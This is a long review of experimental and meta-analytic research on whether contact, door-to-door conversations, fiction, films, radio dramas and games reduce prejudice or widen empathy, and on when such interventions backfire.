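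The effects are small, about the same size as Lowe's 0.08σ for contact alone. In the immigration experiment, the average share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These averages include people who opened the door but didn't stay to talk. If the full immigration conversation affected only the 70% who finished it, its combined effect of 0.08σ would be about 0.11σ for them. Even so, Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need very many conversations to shift public opinion. Still, one conversation with a stranger had a detectable effect months later, in surveys that voters had no reason to connect with the visit.

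The door-to-door conversations about transgender people had only about half the effect of those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman think this may be because the organisations were less experienced. The Miami result may also have been partly luck, since it came from only 501 voters. An earlier canvassing experiment on abortion failed to persuade voters, so exchanging stories doesn't work on every subject.

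### Is hearing the story enough?

In the video-only conversations, 12% of voters talked about an experience of their own, compared with 69% in the version that asked for one. The two versions had similar effects, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. So voters may not need to find a parallel in their own lives, though this had seemed to be the central step in Miami.

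Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three strategies that earlier conversations had combined: recalling a similar experience of one's own (analogic perspective-taking), telling a story about someone else's experience (vicarious perspective-giving), and hearing an outgroup member's story (perspective-getting). Across three field studies, leaving out the first two did not weaken the effects, and conversations that relied only on perspective-getting durably reduced prejudice. A survey experiment also favoured perspective-getting.

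Canvassers listen too, and this may change them. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman argue that trying to persuade voters with opposing views gave activists in three campaigns a chance to hear those voters' perspectives, and could make the activists less hostile to the other side.

Together, these results and the couples experiment don't show that listening increases concern by making people more accurate. The couples experiment didn't measure concern, and the main outcomes in the canvassing experiments were prejudice and policy views, not accuracy. People can also understand each other without feeling concern, as opponents in a conflict do. Writing about a day in someone's life made partners' predictions worse, but writing exercises of this kind had some of the larger effects on attitudes and behaviour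 in Buonaiuto's review.

Few experiments compare listening and imagining directly. The couples experiment did, but with only about 21 couples for each set of instructions. The 2023 field studies show that conversations can work without a prompt to recall one's own experience, but not that imagining has no effect by itself. Listeners may also imagine the speaker's situation without being told to. A fairer test would give some people an outgroup member's own account and others an imagination exercise of the same length, then measure how well they understood that person and how much they would do to help.

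### What neighbours do with a changed mind

People may talk to their friends and families about these conversations afterwards. *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees* (Larson and Lewis, 2024) studied this in four villages in north-western Uganda, a region that hosts many refugees from South Sudan. In about half the households, a visitor spent 10 to 15 minutes telling someone about one refugee's life, encouraging them to take the refugee's perspective, and discussing their worries without judgement. The visits combined all three strategies that Kalla and Broockman separated, so the study doesn't test listening alone.

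On a scale from 6 to 30, attitudes toward refugees warmed by 2.5 points right after the conversation and were still 1.1 points warmer two to three weeks later. The first figure may be inflated because people answered the same questions before and after the conversation in a single visit, and they may have wanted to please the visitor.

Attitudes also warmed in households that had received only a survey. J-PAL describes this as a reduction in prejudice among people who did not take part. That is plausible, but the survey itself or an outside event could also have changed their answers, and the study had no villages without the programme for comparison.

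The stronger evidence comes from villagers' social ties. Larson and Lewis had asked each villager who they visited, ate with, borrowed money from and turned to with surprising news. People closer in this network to someone the conversation had strongly persuaded ended up warmer toward refugees, and those closer to someone who had reacted badly ended up colder. Neither pattern appeared in the answers people gave right after their own conversation, before they could talk to anyone else. Later, 53% of respondents remembered discussing refugees with other villagers since the first survey.

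Larson and Lewis describe the process with a simple model:

later attitude = (1 − e − n) × attitude after the conversation + e × original attitude + n × neighbours' attitude

Here e is the pull of whatever shaped the person's original attitude, and n is the pull of their neighbours. In an invented example, a woman's attitude starts at 18 and the conversation moves it to 21, with e = 0.3 and n = 0.2. If her neighbours' attitude is 24, hers ends at 20.7 and she keeps most of the gain. If theirs is 12, hers ends at 18.3 and she loses nearly all of it.

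The villagers' friendships weren't random, so friends may have changed together for other reasons. The 2024 experiment also wasn't preregistered, although the researchers preregistered a follow-up. *Networks shape political attitude change* (Larson and Lewis, 2026) reports similar results from sixteen Ugandan villages. Attitudes again shifted among people who had not had the conversation, and being close to someone who reacted strongly, whether positively or negatively, predicted the direction of the shift.

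## Do stories, films and broadcasts widen empathy?

A novel, film or radio drama can reach millions of people, while a canvasser can tell a story to only one household at a time. People often conflate the claim that reading fiction makes people better at understanding others in general with the claim that a story about a particular group improves attitudes toward that group. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, a reader could get better at working out what people feel without liking refugees any more than before.

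### Does fiction make people better at understanding others?

In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others than people who had read nonfiction or nothing. One test was Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which participants see photographs of actors' eyes and choose the word that best describes each actor's state of mind. Panero and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2016 but could not, and neither could Samur and colleagues.

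*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2017) pooled 14 published and unpublished studies that had randomly assigned people to read fiction. Fiction readers scored 0.15σ higher on average on tests of social cognition, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.29. But removing any one of four of these studies made the result narrowly miss statistical significance. The effect on the eyes test alone was 0.13σ and not significant.

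The effect's small size helps explain the failed replications. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculate that an experiment needs 551 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Panero and colleagues had 342 fiction readers and at most 189 people in any comparison group, so they had roughly an even chance at best of detecting the effect. The small effect is also a reason to doubt the early positive results, because a small experiment can detect an effect of 0.15σ only if chance exaggerates it.

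The evidence has since grown a good deal. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, found 70 experiments with about 11,000 people, and the average effect on all kinds of thinking was 0.14σ. They also separated the results by what the experiments measured and by what the comparison group did:

| Outcome or comparison | Effects pooled | Advantage of reading fiction | 95% confidence interval |
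|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 106 | 0.16σ | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Understanding mental states | 80 | 0.15σ | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Judgements of outgroups | 52 | 0.14σ | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 44 | 0.11σ | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Moral thinking | 79 | 0.08σ | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Against reading nonfiction | 269 | 0.10σ | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Against reading nothing | 70 | 0.23σ | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Against watching fiction | 14 | 0.31σ | 0.16 to 0.44 |

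Fiction's advantage over nonfiction is only 0.10σ, so about half of its advantage over reading nothing may come from reading of any kind. The last row suggests that watching a story on film does no more for these skills than doing nothing, but it is based on only 14 effects.

"Empathy" in this table covers more than empathic concern. Wimmer and colleagues count the eyes test as a measure of empathy, along with questionnaires about how people usually respond to others, so a gain of 0.16σ doesn't mean that readers felt 0.16σ more concern.

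Publication bias may also have inflated the results. The average effect was 0.18σ in published studies and 0.04σ in unpublished ones, although this difference just missed statistical significance. Other checks were more reassuring, but they are better at detecting whether researchers adjusted their analyses to get stronger results than whether they left weak results unpublished.

### One story or a lifetime of reading

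Most people who praise novels probably have years of reading in mind, which the experiments hardly test. Most of the assigned texts were 1,500 to 6,000 words long and took about 8 to 30 minutes to read. If fiction works by giving readers practice at understanding people, longer texts should have larger effects, but Wimmer and colleagues found no relationship between length and effect. A short story may just prompt people to use skills they already have, in which case the benefit would soon fade. However, few of the texts were long enough to give anyone much practice.

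Evidence on lifelong reading is correlational. In 114 studies with 30,503 people, Wimmer and colleagues found that those who had read more fiction scored slightly higher on empathy (r = 0.11), understanding mental states (0.09) and judgements of outgroups (0.10). Reading fiction was much more strongly linked to verbal ability (0.43) and general cognitive ability (0.26), which makes it hard to attribute the higher empathy scores to the fiction itself. People who are good with words probably read more, and a large vocabulary may also help them on a test where they choose the right word for a facial expression. Fiction did have a stronger overall link than nonfiction (0.16 against 0.09), which suggests that either fiction or the people who like it are distinctive in some way.

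### How a story could change feelings about a group

Stories about a particular group may widen empathy for it more directly, by telling readers something new about its members and giving them someone to care about. Researchers have proposed several ways this might happen.

Psychologists use the term "transportation" for being so absorbed in a story that attention, imagery and feeling are all focused on it. Absorbed readers seem to examine a story's claims less critically and to be more easily persuaded, whether or not the text is labelled as fiction. Kalla and Broockman prefer stories to arguments in door-to-door canvassing for a similar reason, which is that people find stories harder to dispute.

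Identification means taking on a character's viewpoint and goals. In an experiment by de Graaf and colleagues (2012), the perspective a story was told from affected which character readers identified with, and their attitudes tended to move toward that character's. However, a story's perspective doesn't seem to improve readers' general social skills. In *Papers on learning from fiction*, the philosopher Gregory Currie summarises two experiments from 2021, with 258 and 262 people, who read the same short story in the first person or in one of two third-person versions. The version made no difference to their social and moral thinking, and neither absorption nor identification played a detectable role.

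A viewer can also learn from watching someone else's contact with an outgroup. In *Reducing Prejudice Through Narratives*, a study of a story about Muslim and non-Muslim Americans, participants who identified more with the non-Muslim character also liked the Muslim character more, and in turn were less prejudiced against Muslims. They were also less anxious about future meetings with Muslims and more confident that they could hold a conversation. The ingroup character may show viewers that such a meeting can go well. But people who were already open to Muslims may have found it easier to identify with a character who befriends one.

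A much-cited experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2013) used a story about an Arab-Muslim woman who defied stereotypes. Readers had more empathy for Arab Muslims afterwards and less prejudice against them. The largest effect in Dodell-Feder and Tamir's review, 1.51σ, also comes from this paper. It is ten times the average and probably an overestimate. There is also a risk, familiar from contact research, that readers will like a heroine who defies stereotypes but decide she isn't typical of her group.

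### Good portrayals and bad ones

*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas and colleagues, 2020) pooled 79 cases with 21,857 people. Positive portrayals of an outgroup were associated with less prejudice (r = −0.23) and negative portrayals with more (r = 0.31). By the usual conversion, these correlations equal about 0.47σ and 0.65σ, or 10 and 14 points on the feeling thermometer. Anxiety and empathy each partly explained the link, as they did for contact in person. Longer exposure made no difference, nor did whether viewers got to know an outgroup character themselves or watched someone from their own group do so.

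The figure for positive portrayals is close to the −0.21 that Pettigrew and Tropp found for contact, and similar doubts apply. Effects were again stronger in experiments than in surveys, which in contact research was partly a reason for caution.

*Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen, 2026), a newer and much larger review, found weaker links. It combined 1,587 effects from 155 articles, covering about 350,000 people. More favourable coverage was only weakly associated with more favourable attitudes. Negative coverage was more strongly associated with negative attitudes than positive coverage was with positive ones. Banas and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant in their smaller review.

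The total amount of media people consumed had no significant relationship with their attitudes, so what they watch or read probably matters more than how much. Portrayals were related to attitudes when the evaluation came from members of the ethnic minority, but not when it came from the majority. This fits the canvassing experiments, in which hearing an outgroup member's own story seemed to be enough. It fits less well with the idea that viewers need a guide from their own group.

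We can't tell from any of these correlations how much the media change people and how much people choose media that suit them. Someone who dislikes immigrants may seek out news that is hostile to them. Three experiments avoided this problem by assigning material to people at random.

### A year of radio in Rwanda

After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, survivors, perpetrators and their families often had to live near each other again. Paluck (2009, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*) tested a radio soap opera set in two fictional Rwandan communities, with messages about reducing prejudice and violence and recovering from trauma. For a year, one group of Rwandans listened to it while a control group listened to a soap opera about health, so only the content differed.

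The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was normal in their society and how they behaved. These changes concerned intermarriage, open dissent, trust, empathy, cooperation and the healing of trauma. But Paluck found little change in their personal beliefs. For example, a man might still privately doubt that people from the two groups should marry, but come to think that his neighbours accept it and stop objecting aloud.

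Most studies of prejudice measure attitudes in the hope that behaviour will follow. This result challenges that approach, because a survey of personal beliefs alone would have made the drama look like a failure. Paluck argues that programmes should prioritise communicating social norms over changing private beliefs. Her results also pointed to a role for emotion and group discussion. Discussion plausibly matters because listeners who hear neighbours approve of a character learn about the neighbours as well as the character. The same broadcast might therefore do less for people who listen alone, or do harm where the discussion turns hostile. J-PAL reports that a perspective-taking radio show in the Democratic Republic of Congo increased intolerance.

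### A migrant's journey, watched or played

More than five million people had left Venezuela by 2020, and Colombia had taken in more of them than any other country. Colombians' attitudes toward the newcomers had worsened sharply. *In Someone Else's Shoes* (Rodríguez Chatruc and Rozo, 2021) describes an online experiment in Bogotá that tested two ways of telling a migrant's story.

Some participants watched a documentary of less than seven minutes about Venezuelans crossing the border on foot. In it, women talk about being separated from their children, and men sleep on a freezing street because the shelter has room only for women and children. Other participants played a game as Mile Rodríguez, a fictional mother of two whose story a writer based on interviews with migrants. They chose which city to move to, got voice messages from her relatives and could write a letter to her mother. The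 game took 29 minutes on average. The final sample had 243 people in the film group, 316 in the game group and 272 in a control group that only answered the survey.

Everyone then received 10,000 pesos (about $2.50) to keep or to share between a charity for Venezuelan migrants and one that builds houses for Colombians. In the control group, 66.7% gave something to the Venezuelan charity. The film raised that share by 11.1 percentage points and the game by 10.6. Giving to the Colombian charity barely changed, so the outgroup gained without any clear loss to the ingroup.

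Each treatment improved overall attitudes by 0.33σ, but answers did not improve on every question. Participants became more willing to blame Venezuelans' poverty on circumstances and to support government help for them. They were not significantly less likely to think that Colombians should come first for jobs or should have the right to keep Venezuelans out of their neighbourhoods. Only the game clearly raised trust, by 0.29σ. Neither treatment significantly raised participants' general concern for unfortunate people, so these stories could make people more generous to one group without making them more empathic overall.

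The main weakness is the control group, which did nothing before the survey. People who have just watched a film about Venezuelan migrants can easily guess why a Venezuelan charity is on the list. Rodríguez Chatruc and Rozo reply that the survey was anonymous, that the money was real and that many participants were willing to express prejudice. They also measured prejudice indirectly, by asking participants how many items on a list annoyed them, but not which ones. Half of the participants had an extra item on their list, about foreigners coming to live in the country. In the control group, this item raised the average number of annoying items from 1.96 to 2.08, which implies that it annoyed about 12% of people.

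Among participants given the longer list, the average was 0.15 lower in the game group than in the control group. The researchers take this as evidence that participants weren't just trying to please them. But the item about foreigners had added only 0.12 to the average, so some of the difference must come from chance or from the other items. The donations are better evidence, although the experiment measured them only right after the film or game.

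In a later policy brief, *Reducing Prejudice Against Venezuelan Migrants in Colombia*, the same researchers recommend the film for public campaigns because it was at least four times as effective per minute as the game. The total effects were similar, so that ratio comes almost entirely from the film's shorter length. Still, an online campaign can hold people's attention much more easily for seven minutes than for half an hour.

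Hungarian researchers had already tested a game about the Roma, an ethnic minority who face widespread hostility. In *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos (2017) randomly assigned young adults to play either a game that put them in the position of a Roma character or an unrelated online game. This was a fairer comparison than the one in Colombia because the control group also played a game. The researchers registered their design before collecting data and reported every analysis they had planned.

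The game reduced prejudice by about half the difference in prejudice between voters for Hungary's far-right party and voters for its centre-right party. The effect lasted at least a month, and players also became less likely to say they would vote for the far right. They became less hostile to refugees too, although the game was about the Roma. Because the researchers assigned the game at random, players' general tolerance can't explain why the effect extended to refugees, as it could in the surveys of contact. But these results were based on players' answers to questions, and nobody measured whether they treated Roma people or refugees any better.

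### Stories about monkeys and lizards

The groups discussed so far have all been human, but stories about animals test whether concern can extend to beings with very different bodies. Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty*, told from the point of view of a working horse, prompted bans on many common cruel practices. In Poland, Małecki and colleagues found in 2016 that people who read a passage from a novel about an abused monkey cared more about animal welfare than people who read a different passage from the same book. In later work, they found an effect after a week among 62 people, but none after two months among 410, and no effect on donations.

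Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, ran preregistered experiments in Britain with an English translation of the monkey story. They measured concern for animal welfare on a scale from 1 to 7 and asked participants whether they would give £1 of their pay to an animal charity.

| Fiction text | Compared with | Average concern | Willingness to donate |
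|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey, with milder abuse | True story about a monkey | 5.52 against 5.42 | No significant difference |
| Monkey, with milder abuse | Facts about a monkey | 5.52 against 5.34 | No significant difference |
| Monkey, with milder abuse | Article about dark matter | 5.52 against 5.20 (significant) | Higher |
| Monkey, with the original violence | Unrelated article | 5.46 against 5.45 | Lower |
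| Monkey or lizard | Non-fiction story about the same animal | about 5.69 against 5.37 (significant) | No difference |

The milder story did better than an article about dark matter, but the original, more violent one had no advantage over an unrelated text, and its readers were less willing to donate. Perhaps the violence upset them so much that they wanted to stop thinking about the subject, as Buonaiuto suspects happens with harsh scenes in virtual reality. But donations were higher in one experiment and lower in another, so chance is at least as likely an explanation. British participants also started with a high level of concern, which left less room for improvement than in Poland, where average scores were below 4.11.

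Petterson and colleagues included a lizard as well as a monkey because people usually give lizards less moral weight and see them as less like humans. Fiction's advantage over nonfiction, measured by concern about animals in general, was 0.45 points for the lizard and 0.19 for the monkey, though chance could explain the difference between the two. These results give no sign that a story works only when the animal resembles us. Readers of the fictional lizard story also agreed more strongly that they had imagined being in the animal's position (5.92 out of 7, against 4.95 for the nonfiction version).

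So an unfamiliar body doesn't seem to stop readers from taking an animal's side. But Petterson and colleagues point out that writers often convey an animal's point of view by describing its experiences in human terms. Readers may therefore be responding to a familiar kind of mind in a strange body, and might find it harder to care about a creature whose inner life was also strange. Expressing concern also required no sacrifice, and fiction readers were no more willing than nonfiction readers to give up £1, whichever animal they had read about.

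## When do these methods backfire?

An intervention backfires when it leaves people more hostile or less helpful than no intervention would have. Lowe's predictions for new contact programmes suggest that slight backfires are probably common. Larger ones have several causes, some much better supported by evidence than others.

The choice of comparison group matters here too. If people with a lot of contact end up more hostile than people with a little, both groups may still be less hostile than people with none. The comparison can also make contact look more helpful than it is. Lowe notes that in the computer classes for Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria, spending time only with one's own group had a negative effect. A mixed class could therefore look helpful beside a single-religion class and still do no better than no class.

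### Bad encounters

Contact programmes try to make meetings pleasant, but everyday encounters are sometimes rude, frightening or humiliating. For decades, researchers mostly studied positive contact or recorded how much contact people had without asking how it went. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, sorted 238 samples, with 152,985 people in all, by the kind of contact:

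| Kind of contact | Samples | Correlation with prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 117 | −0.23 |
| Mixed or neutral | 19 | −0.19 |
| Negative | 71 | 0.39 |
| Unclear | 31 | −0.04 |

By the usual conversion, positive contact is associated with 0.47σ less prejudice and negative contact with 0.85σ more, or about 10 and 18 points on the feeling thermometer. The correlation across all 238 samples is almost exactly zero, but it depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run, so it doesn't show that everyday contact makes no difference on balance. People usually report more good encounters than bad ones, so many small benefits could outweigh an occasional large harm.

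The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who already dislikes a group may start arguments with its members, or remember a dull conversation as an unpleasant one. In the 24 samples whose design ruled out self-selection, positive and negative contact had effects of the same size (0.24 each). Only nine of those samples concerned negative contact, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the large gap in the table comes mainly from studies in which people had some choice about contact.

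Paolini and colleagues think that choice itself helps to explain the gap. They borrow a model that Denrell published in 2005, in which people repeat pleasant experiences and avoid repeating unpleasant ones. Suppose that half of all encounters with an outgroup are pleasant (+1) and half are unpleasant (−1). Everyone has one encounter. Those who have a bad one never go back, while those who have a good one go back once more and average the two. Half of the people finish with an impression of −1, a quarter with 0 and a quarter with +1:

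average impression = (½ × −1) + (¼ × 0) + (¼ × 1) = −0.25

The encounters were neutral on average, and nobody gave the bad ones extra weight. The average impression was still negative because people whose first encounters went badly never got the chance to correct their impression.

If this is right, negative contact should outweigh positive contact mainly where people can avoid the outgroup. Paolini and colleagues tested this with eight indicators of choice. Four fitted the prediction, two made no difference and two went the other way, including the most direct indicator, whether people could opt out of the contact. Negative contact had a stronger link with prejudice among people who couldn't opt out (0.49) than among those who could (0.38). The 0.49 figure comes from only seven samples, but it is plausible that being stuck with an unpleasant colleague is worse than meeting an unpleasant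 stranger once.

It is well established that bad encounters are linked to more prejudice, and that this link is stronger than the one between good encounters and less prejudice. The difference was especially large among people who were already prejudiced, when the contact was with stigmatised or low-status groups, and in informal settings. Why this happens is much less certain. Programmes may be able to limit the damage by keeping people together long enough to recover from a bad start, as some mixed teams in the West Bengal food factory did.

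### Good programmes that reduce later interest

People can also live near an outgroup but rarely interact with its members. *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025) notes that exposure to refugees reduced support for the far right among Austrians but increased it among Greeks. Researchers in both cases emphasised whether locals and refugees had sustained, positive interactions. The programme that Mousa and colleagues tested in Lebanon provided such interactions, but one of its effects was still negative.

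Lebanese state schools teach Lebanese children in the morning and Syrian refugees in the afternoon. About half of the children in the study had no friend from the other group. The researchers assigned 887 young people, with a median age of 12, to mixed or single-nationality classes of about eleven. Each class met for two hours a week for 12 weeks to practise skills such as managing anger and solving problems together. Each class also had lessons in either empathy or health and nutrition. Neither set explicitly covered the conflict between Syrians and Lebanese.

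Three to four weeks after the programme, the researchers invited everyone to a Syrian dance event and a Lebanese one. Children from mixed classes were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to attend the other group's event. The whole drop came from the Lebanese children. Mixed classes had no average effect on prejudice, but they made children more confident about resolving conflicts.

Empathy lessons without contact did better. Children who received them felt closer to the other group, and Lebanese children became more willing to let Syrian refugees stay in the country. But Lebanese children who received both treatments had worse results than those who received contact alone, although Mousa and colleagues had expected the two to reinforce each other. Some of the benefits of the empathy lessons look implausibly large, including a rise of 70 percentage points on a question about refugee policy,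 and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effects. The benefits and harms come from the same sample, which is a reason for caution about both.

A second example comes from the youth camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in India. In *Creating Cohesive Communities*, Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 412 boys aged 13 to 18 to a 12-day camp or to no camp. Within the camps, some of the ten-boy teams had five Hindus and five Muslims, and others had eight Hindus and two Muslims. Hindu boys therefore had more contact with Muslims on the evenly split teams, while Muslim boys had more contact with Hindus on the uneven ones.

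Six weeks later, the researchers asked each boy how much he would pay to spend an hour or two playing games with a stranger whose name suggested the other religion. They started at a price of 80 rupees and worked down until they were offering to pay him 200. Boys with more outgroup teammates were 0.22σ less willing to play than boys with fewer, and 0.21σ less likely to put being Indian ahead of being Hindu or Muslim. Yet they had made 0.42σ more close friends of the other religion. The negative effects came from the Hindu boys.

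The camps themselves did not backfire. Compared with boys who stayed at home, campers were willing to pay 43% more to play with an outgroup stranger, and they no longer favoured their own religion when giving money to strangers. A year later, they still had twice as many outgroup friends. The harm appears only when campers who had more contact are compared with campers who had less. It is also uncertain, because if team make-up had no effect, a difference of 0.22σ or more would still arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), and this was one of several outcomes measured.

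### Saturation, group shares and threat

The simplest explanation for the Lebanese result is saturation. Twelve weeks in a small mixed class may have satisfied the children's interest in meeting the other group, in which case they stayed home because they saw no need for another event, not out of hostility. Consistent with this, the people who had the most contact before the programme were also the least likely to attend.

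But saturation should affect Syrians as well as Lebanese, and only the Lebanese stayed away. Lebanese children in mixed classes were also less likely to recommend the programme to others, which suggests that some hadn't enjoyed it. Mousa and colleagues therefore also consider threat as an explanation. Members of a dominant group may feel their position is at risk when they must treat a lower-status group as equals, or feel uncomfortable when a lesson conflicts with their beliefs about that group. Earlier studies suggest this is most likely when people hear about suffering their own group is to blame for. Threat could explain why adding empathy lessons made things worse, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

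The mix of Hindus and Muslims on each team may explain the result in the Indian camps. The uneven teams roughly matched the population of West Bengal, so Hindus on the evenly split teams met far more Muslims than they were used to. Lowe suggests that the first few teammates from the other group may improve relations while further ones do harm. The camps had no all-Hindu teams, so they couldn't test whether the first few help.

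Other research gives the idea some support. After a resettlement programme in Indonesia, ethnic groups integrated better in communities with many small groups than in those with a few large ones. German pupils' preference for their own group was strongest when about half of their classmates were immigrants. However, Ghosh and colleagues found no overall difference between boys on evenly split teams and all the other boys. An even split therefore doesn't seem to be bad for everyone, and the Hindus' sense of threat is a more plausible explanation than the split alone.

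Mousa and colleagues cite a third case in which members of the majority reacted badly, among Jewish students at Israeli universities. Three studies are enough to take the pattern seriously, but it isn't a general rule, because in Lemmer and Wagner's review of contact programmes, the attitudes of ethnic majorities improved more than those of minorities.

Members of minorities can also react badly. One of the two Indian camps added group rituals, such as singing the national anthem, wearing uniforms, chanting at matches and dancing in unison. The rituals made Hindu boys more generous to outgroup strangers relative to strangers of their own religion (by 0.33σ). They made Muslim boys less generous by the same measure (by 0.36σ), less willing to play with an outgroup stranger (by 0.46σ) and more likely to miss days of camp. The average effect across both groups was about zero, so the average alone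 would have hidden these differences. These subgroup results come from one experiment and need repeating, but they show why a programme should report its effects on each group separately.

### Imagining a rival

Unlike contact, which backfires through interactions between people, perspective-taking can backfire when someone is alone. It makes people think about what others want, which may give them reason for suspicion in a competition.

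*When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) reports a series of experiments in which members of a group divided a limited resource. People usually think they deserve more than their fair share. Members who considered the others' points of view said it would be fair to take less, but they actually took more. Thinking about the others had led them to expect selfish behaviour, so they behaved selfishly first. The effect was weaker when the situation called for cooperation.

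In *From Glue to Gasoline*, Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues (2013) found that perspective-taking in competitive situations made people more willing to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive a partner and cheat on a word puzzle. It didn't have this effect in cooperative situations. The researchers describe perspective-taking as an amplifier of whatever relationship already exists.

This is one of the better-supported ways in which perspective-taking backfires, because two teams found it with several different tasks. But the evidence comes from laboratory experiments done before preregistration became common, and the rivals weren't necessarily members of groups with a history of conflict. The first set of experiments also shows that surveys can mislead, because a survey about fairness would have made the exercise look like a success while people's behaviour was getting worse.

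### Imagining a critic or a stereotype

Perspective-taking can also turn a person's attention back to themselves. Someone about to meet an outgroup member may try to imagine that person's thoughts and end up wondering, "What do they think of me?" In *Helpful Only in the Abstract?* (Vorauer and Sasaki, 2009), white Canadians learned about the hardships of an Aboriginal person. Trying to empathise improved participants' attitudes when they were only observers. When they expected to talk with an Aboriginal person, trying to empathise made them think about how Aboriginal people might stereotype white people, and the benefit disappeared.

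This could be a serious problem for programmes that use a perspective-taking exercise to prepare people for a meeting, because the meeting makes them worry about being judged. But the finding comes mostly from one research group's laboratory work. The Turkish school programme did well in mixed classrooms, so the problem doesn't seem to arise everywhere. However, its pupils had months to get used to each other, whereas participants in the Canadian experiment were preparing to meet a stranger.

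Perspective-taking can also increase stereotyping when no meeting follows. In *Perspective Taking Can Increase Stereotyping*, Skorinko and Sinclair (2013) asked participants to take the perspective of someone from a stereotyped group, and varied how clearly that person fitted the stereotype. Perspective-taking could increase stereotyping when the fit was obvious, but was more likely to help when it was ambiguous. This makes sense if people use what they already believe to fill in what they don't know, as they seem to do when they guess a partner's opinions. Contact is supposed to spread goodwill more easily when the person met seems typical of their group, so the people best suited to contact may be poor choices for perspective-taking. However, a few laboratory experiments are too little evidence for a firm rule.

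Buonaiuto argues that these problems begin before the exercise. People already have views of each group and may see some groups as a threat, which could affect how willing and able they are to take a group member's perspective. An exercise can't help someone who refuses to do it or does it with hostility. She studied this in two surveys and an analysis of her pooled experiments, for which experts rated the historical relationship between the groups. She concludes that the existing relationship and people's motivation both matter. The surveys measured threat and willingness at the same time, so they can't show that threat causes the reluctance.

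### Starting a discussion without guiding it

The radio drama in Rwanda seemed to work partly because people listened and talked together. In *Is It Better Not to Talk?*, Paluck (2010) tested a more deliberate attempt to start discussions, using a field experiment during a violent conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. All listeners could hear a soap opera about relations between communities. In randomly chosen broadcast areas, it was followed by a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss the story and consider other people's points of view.

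The talk show got people talking, but its listeners became more intolerant and more aware of their grievances than people who had only the soap opera. They were also less likely to help members of groups they disliked. The result is more worrying because helping was a real choice, not just an answer to a question about attitudes.

Listeners to the talk show held their own discussions with nobody to guide them. When people with similar grievances talk to each other, they may give each other reasons to stay angry. By contrast, a trained visitor guided each canvassing conversation. The Ugandan villages offer some support for this explanation, since people whose friends had reacted badly to a conversation about refugees became colder themselves. Still, the Congolese result comes from one experiment in one conflict. That experiment tested adding a talk show to a drama, so it doesn't show that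 the drama did harm or that discussion usually does.

### Warmer relations and pressure for change

Even when contact reduces prejudice as intended, it may harm disadvantaged groups by making their members less likely to push for change. These groups often win better treatment through collective action, such as protests and petitions, and people are more likely to take part when they think their group is treated unjustly. Someone with kind friends in the advantaged group may notice less discrimination, feel less angry or begin to care less about the boundary between the groups. Their own life may be more pleasant while the laws and institutions that hold their group back stay the same.

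Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. The first column of figures shows how strongly contact of any kind was related to three outcomes. The other two come from the smaller set of studies that measured both good and bad contact, and show the link for each kind after allowing for the other:

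| Outcome | Contact overall | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing injustice or discrimination | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Collective action | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Support for policies that help the group | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

People with more contact were slightly less supportive of change on all three measures, although the result for collective action could be due to chance. These links are less than half as strong as the link between contact and lower prejudice. They also vary enough that Reimer and Sengupta predict between a quarter and just over a third of studies would find the opposite. In one study, Inuit who had more exposure to non-indigenous Canadians saw more discrimination against their group, perhaps because they had more opportunity to compare their lives with other people's.

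Once Reimer and Sengupta adjusted for negative contact, positive contact no longer had a clear link with any of the outcomes. They suggest that unpleasant encounters motivate people to seek change, and that people with many good encounters are less motivated mainly because they have fewer bad ones. But a rough calculation shows that having fewer bad encounters would account for only a small part of the −0.07 in the first column. The correlation between good and bad contact is −0.16, and multiplying it by 0.14, the link between bad contact and seeing injustice, gives about −0.02. Most of the remaining −0.05 is still there after the adjustment, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. For collective action, the studies that measured both kinds of contact seem to have found little effect of positive contact even before the adjustment.

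Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from surveys taken at a single time and only two from experiments. The link might arise because activists avoid making friends in the advantaged group, or because well-paid work brings people both more such friends and less discrimination. The typical sample had 287 people, but a study would need well over a thousand to detect links this small reliably. Positive contact might slightly weaken the demand for change, but it seems no one has shown that it does.

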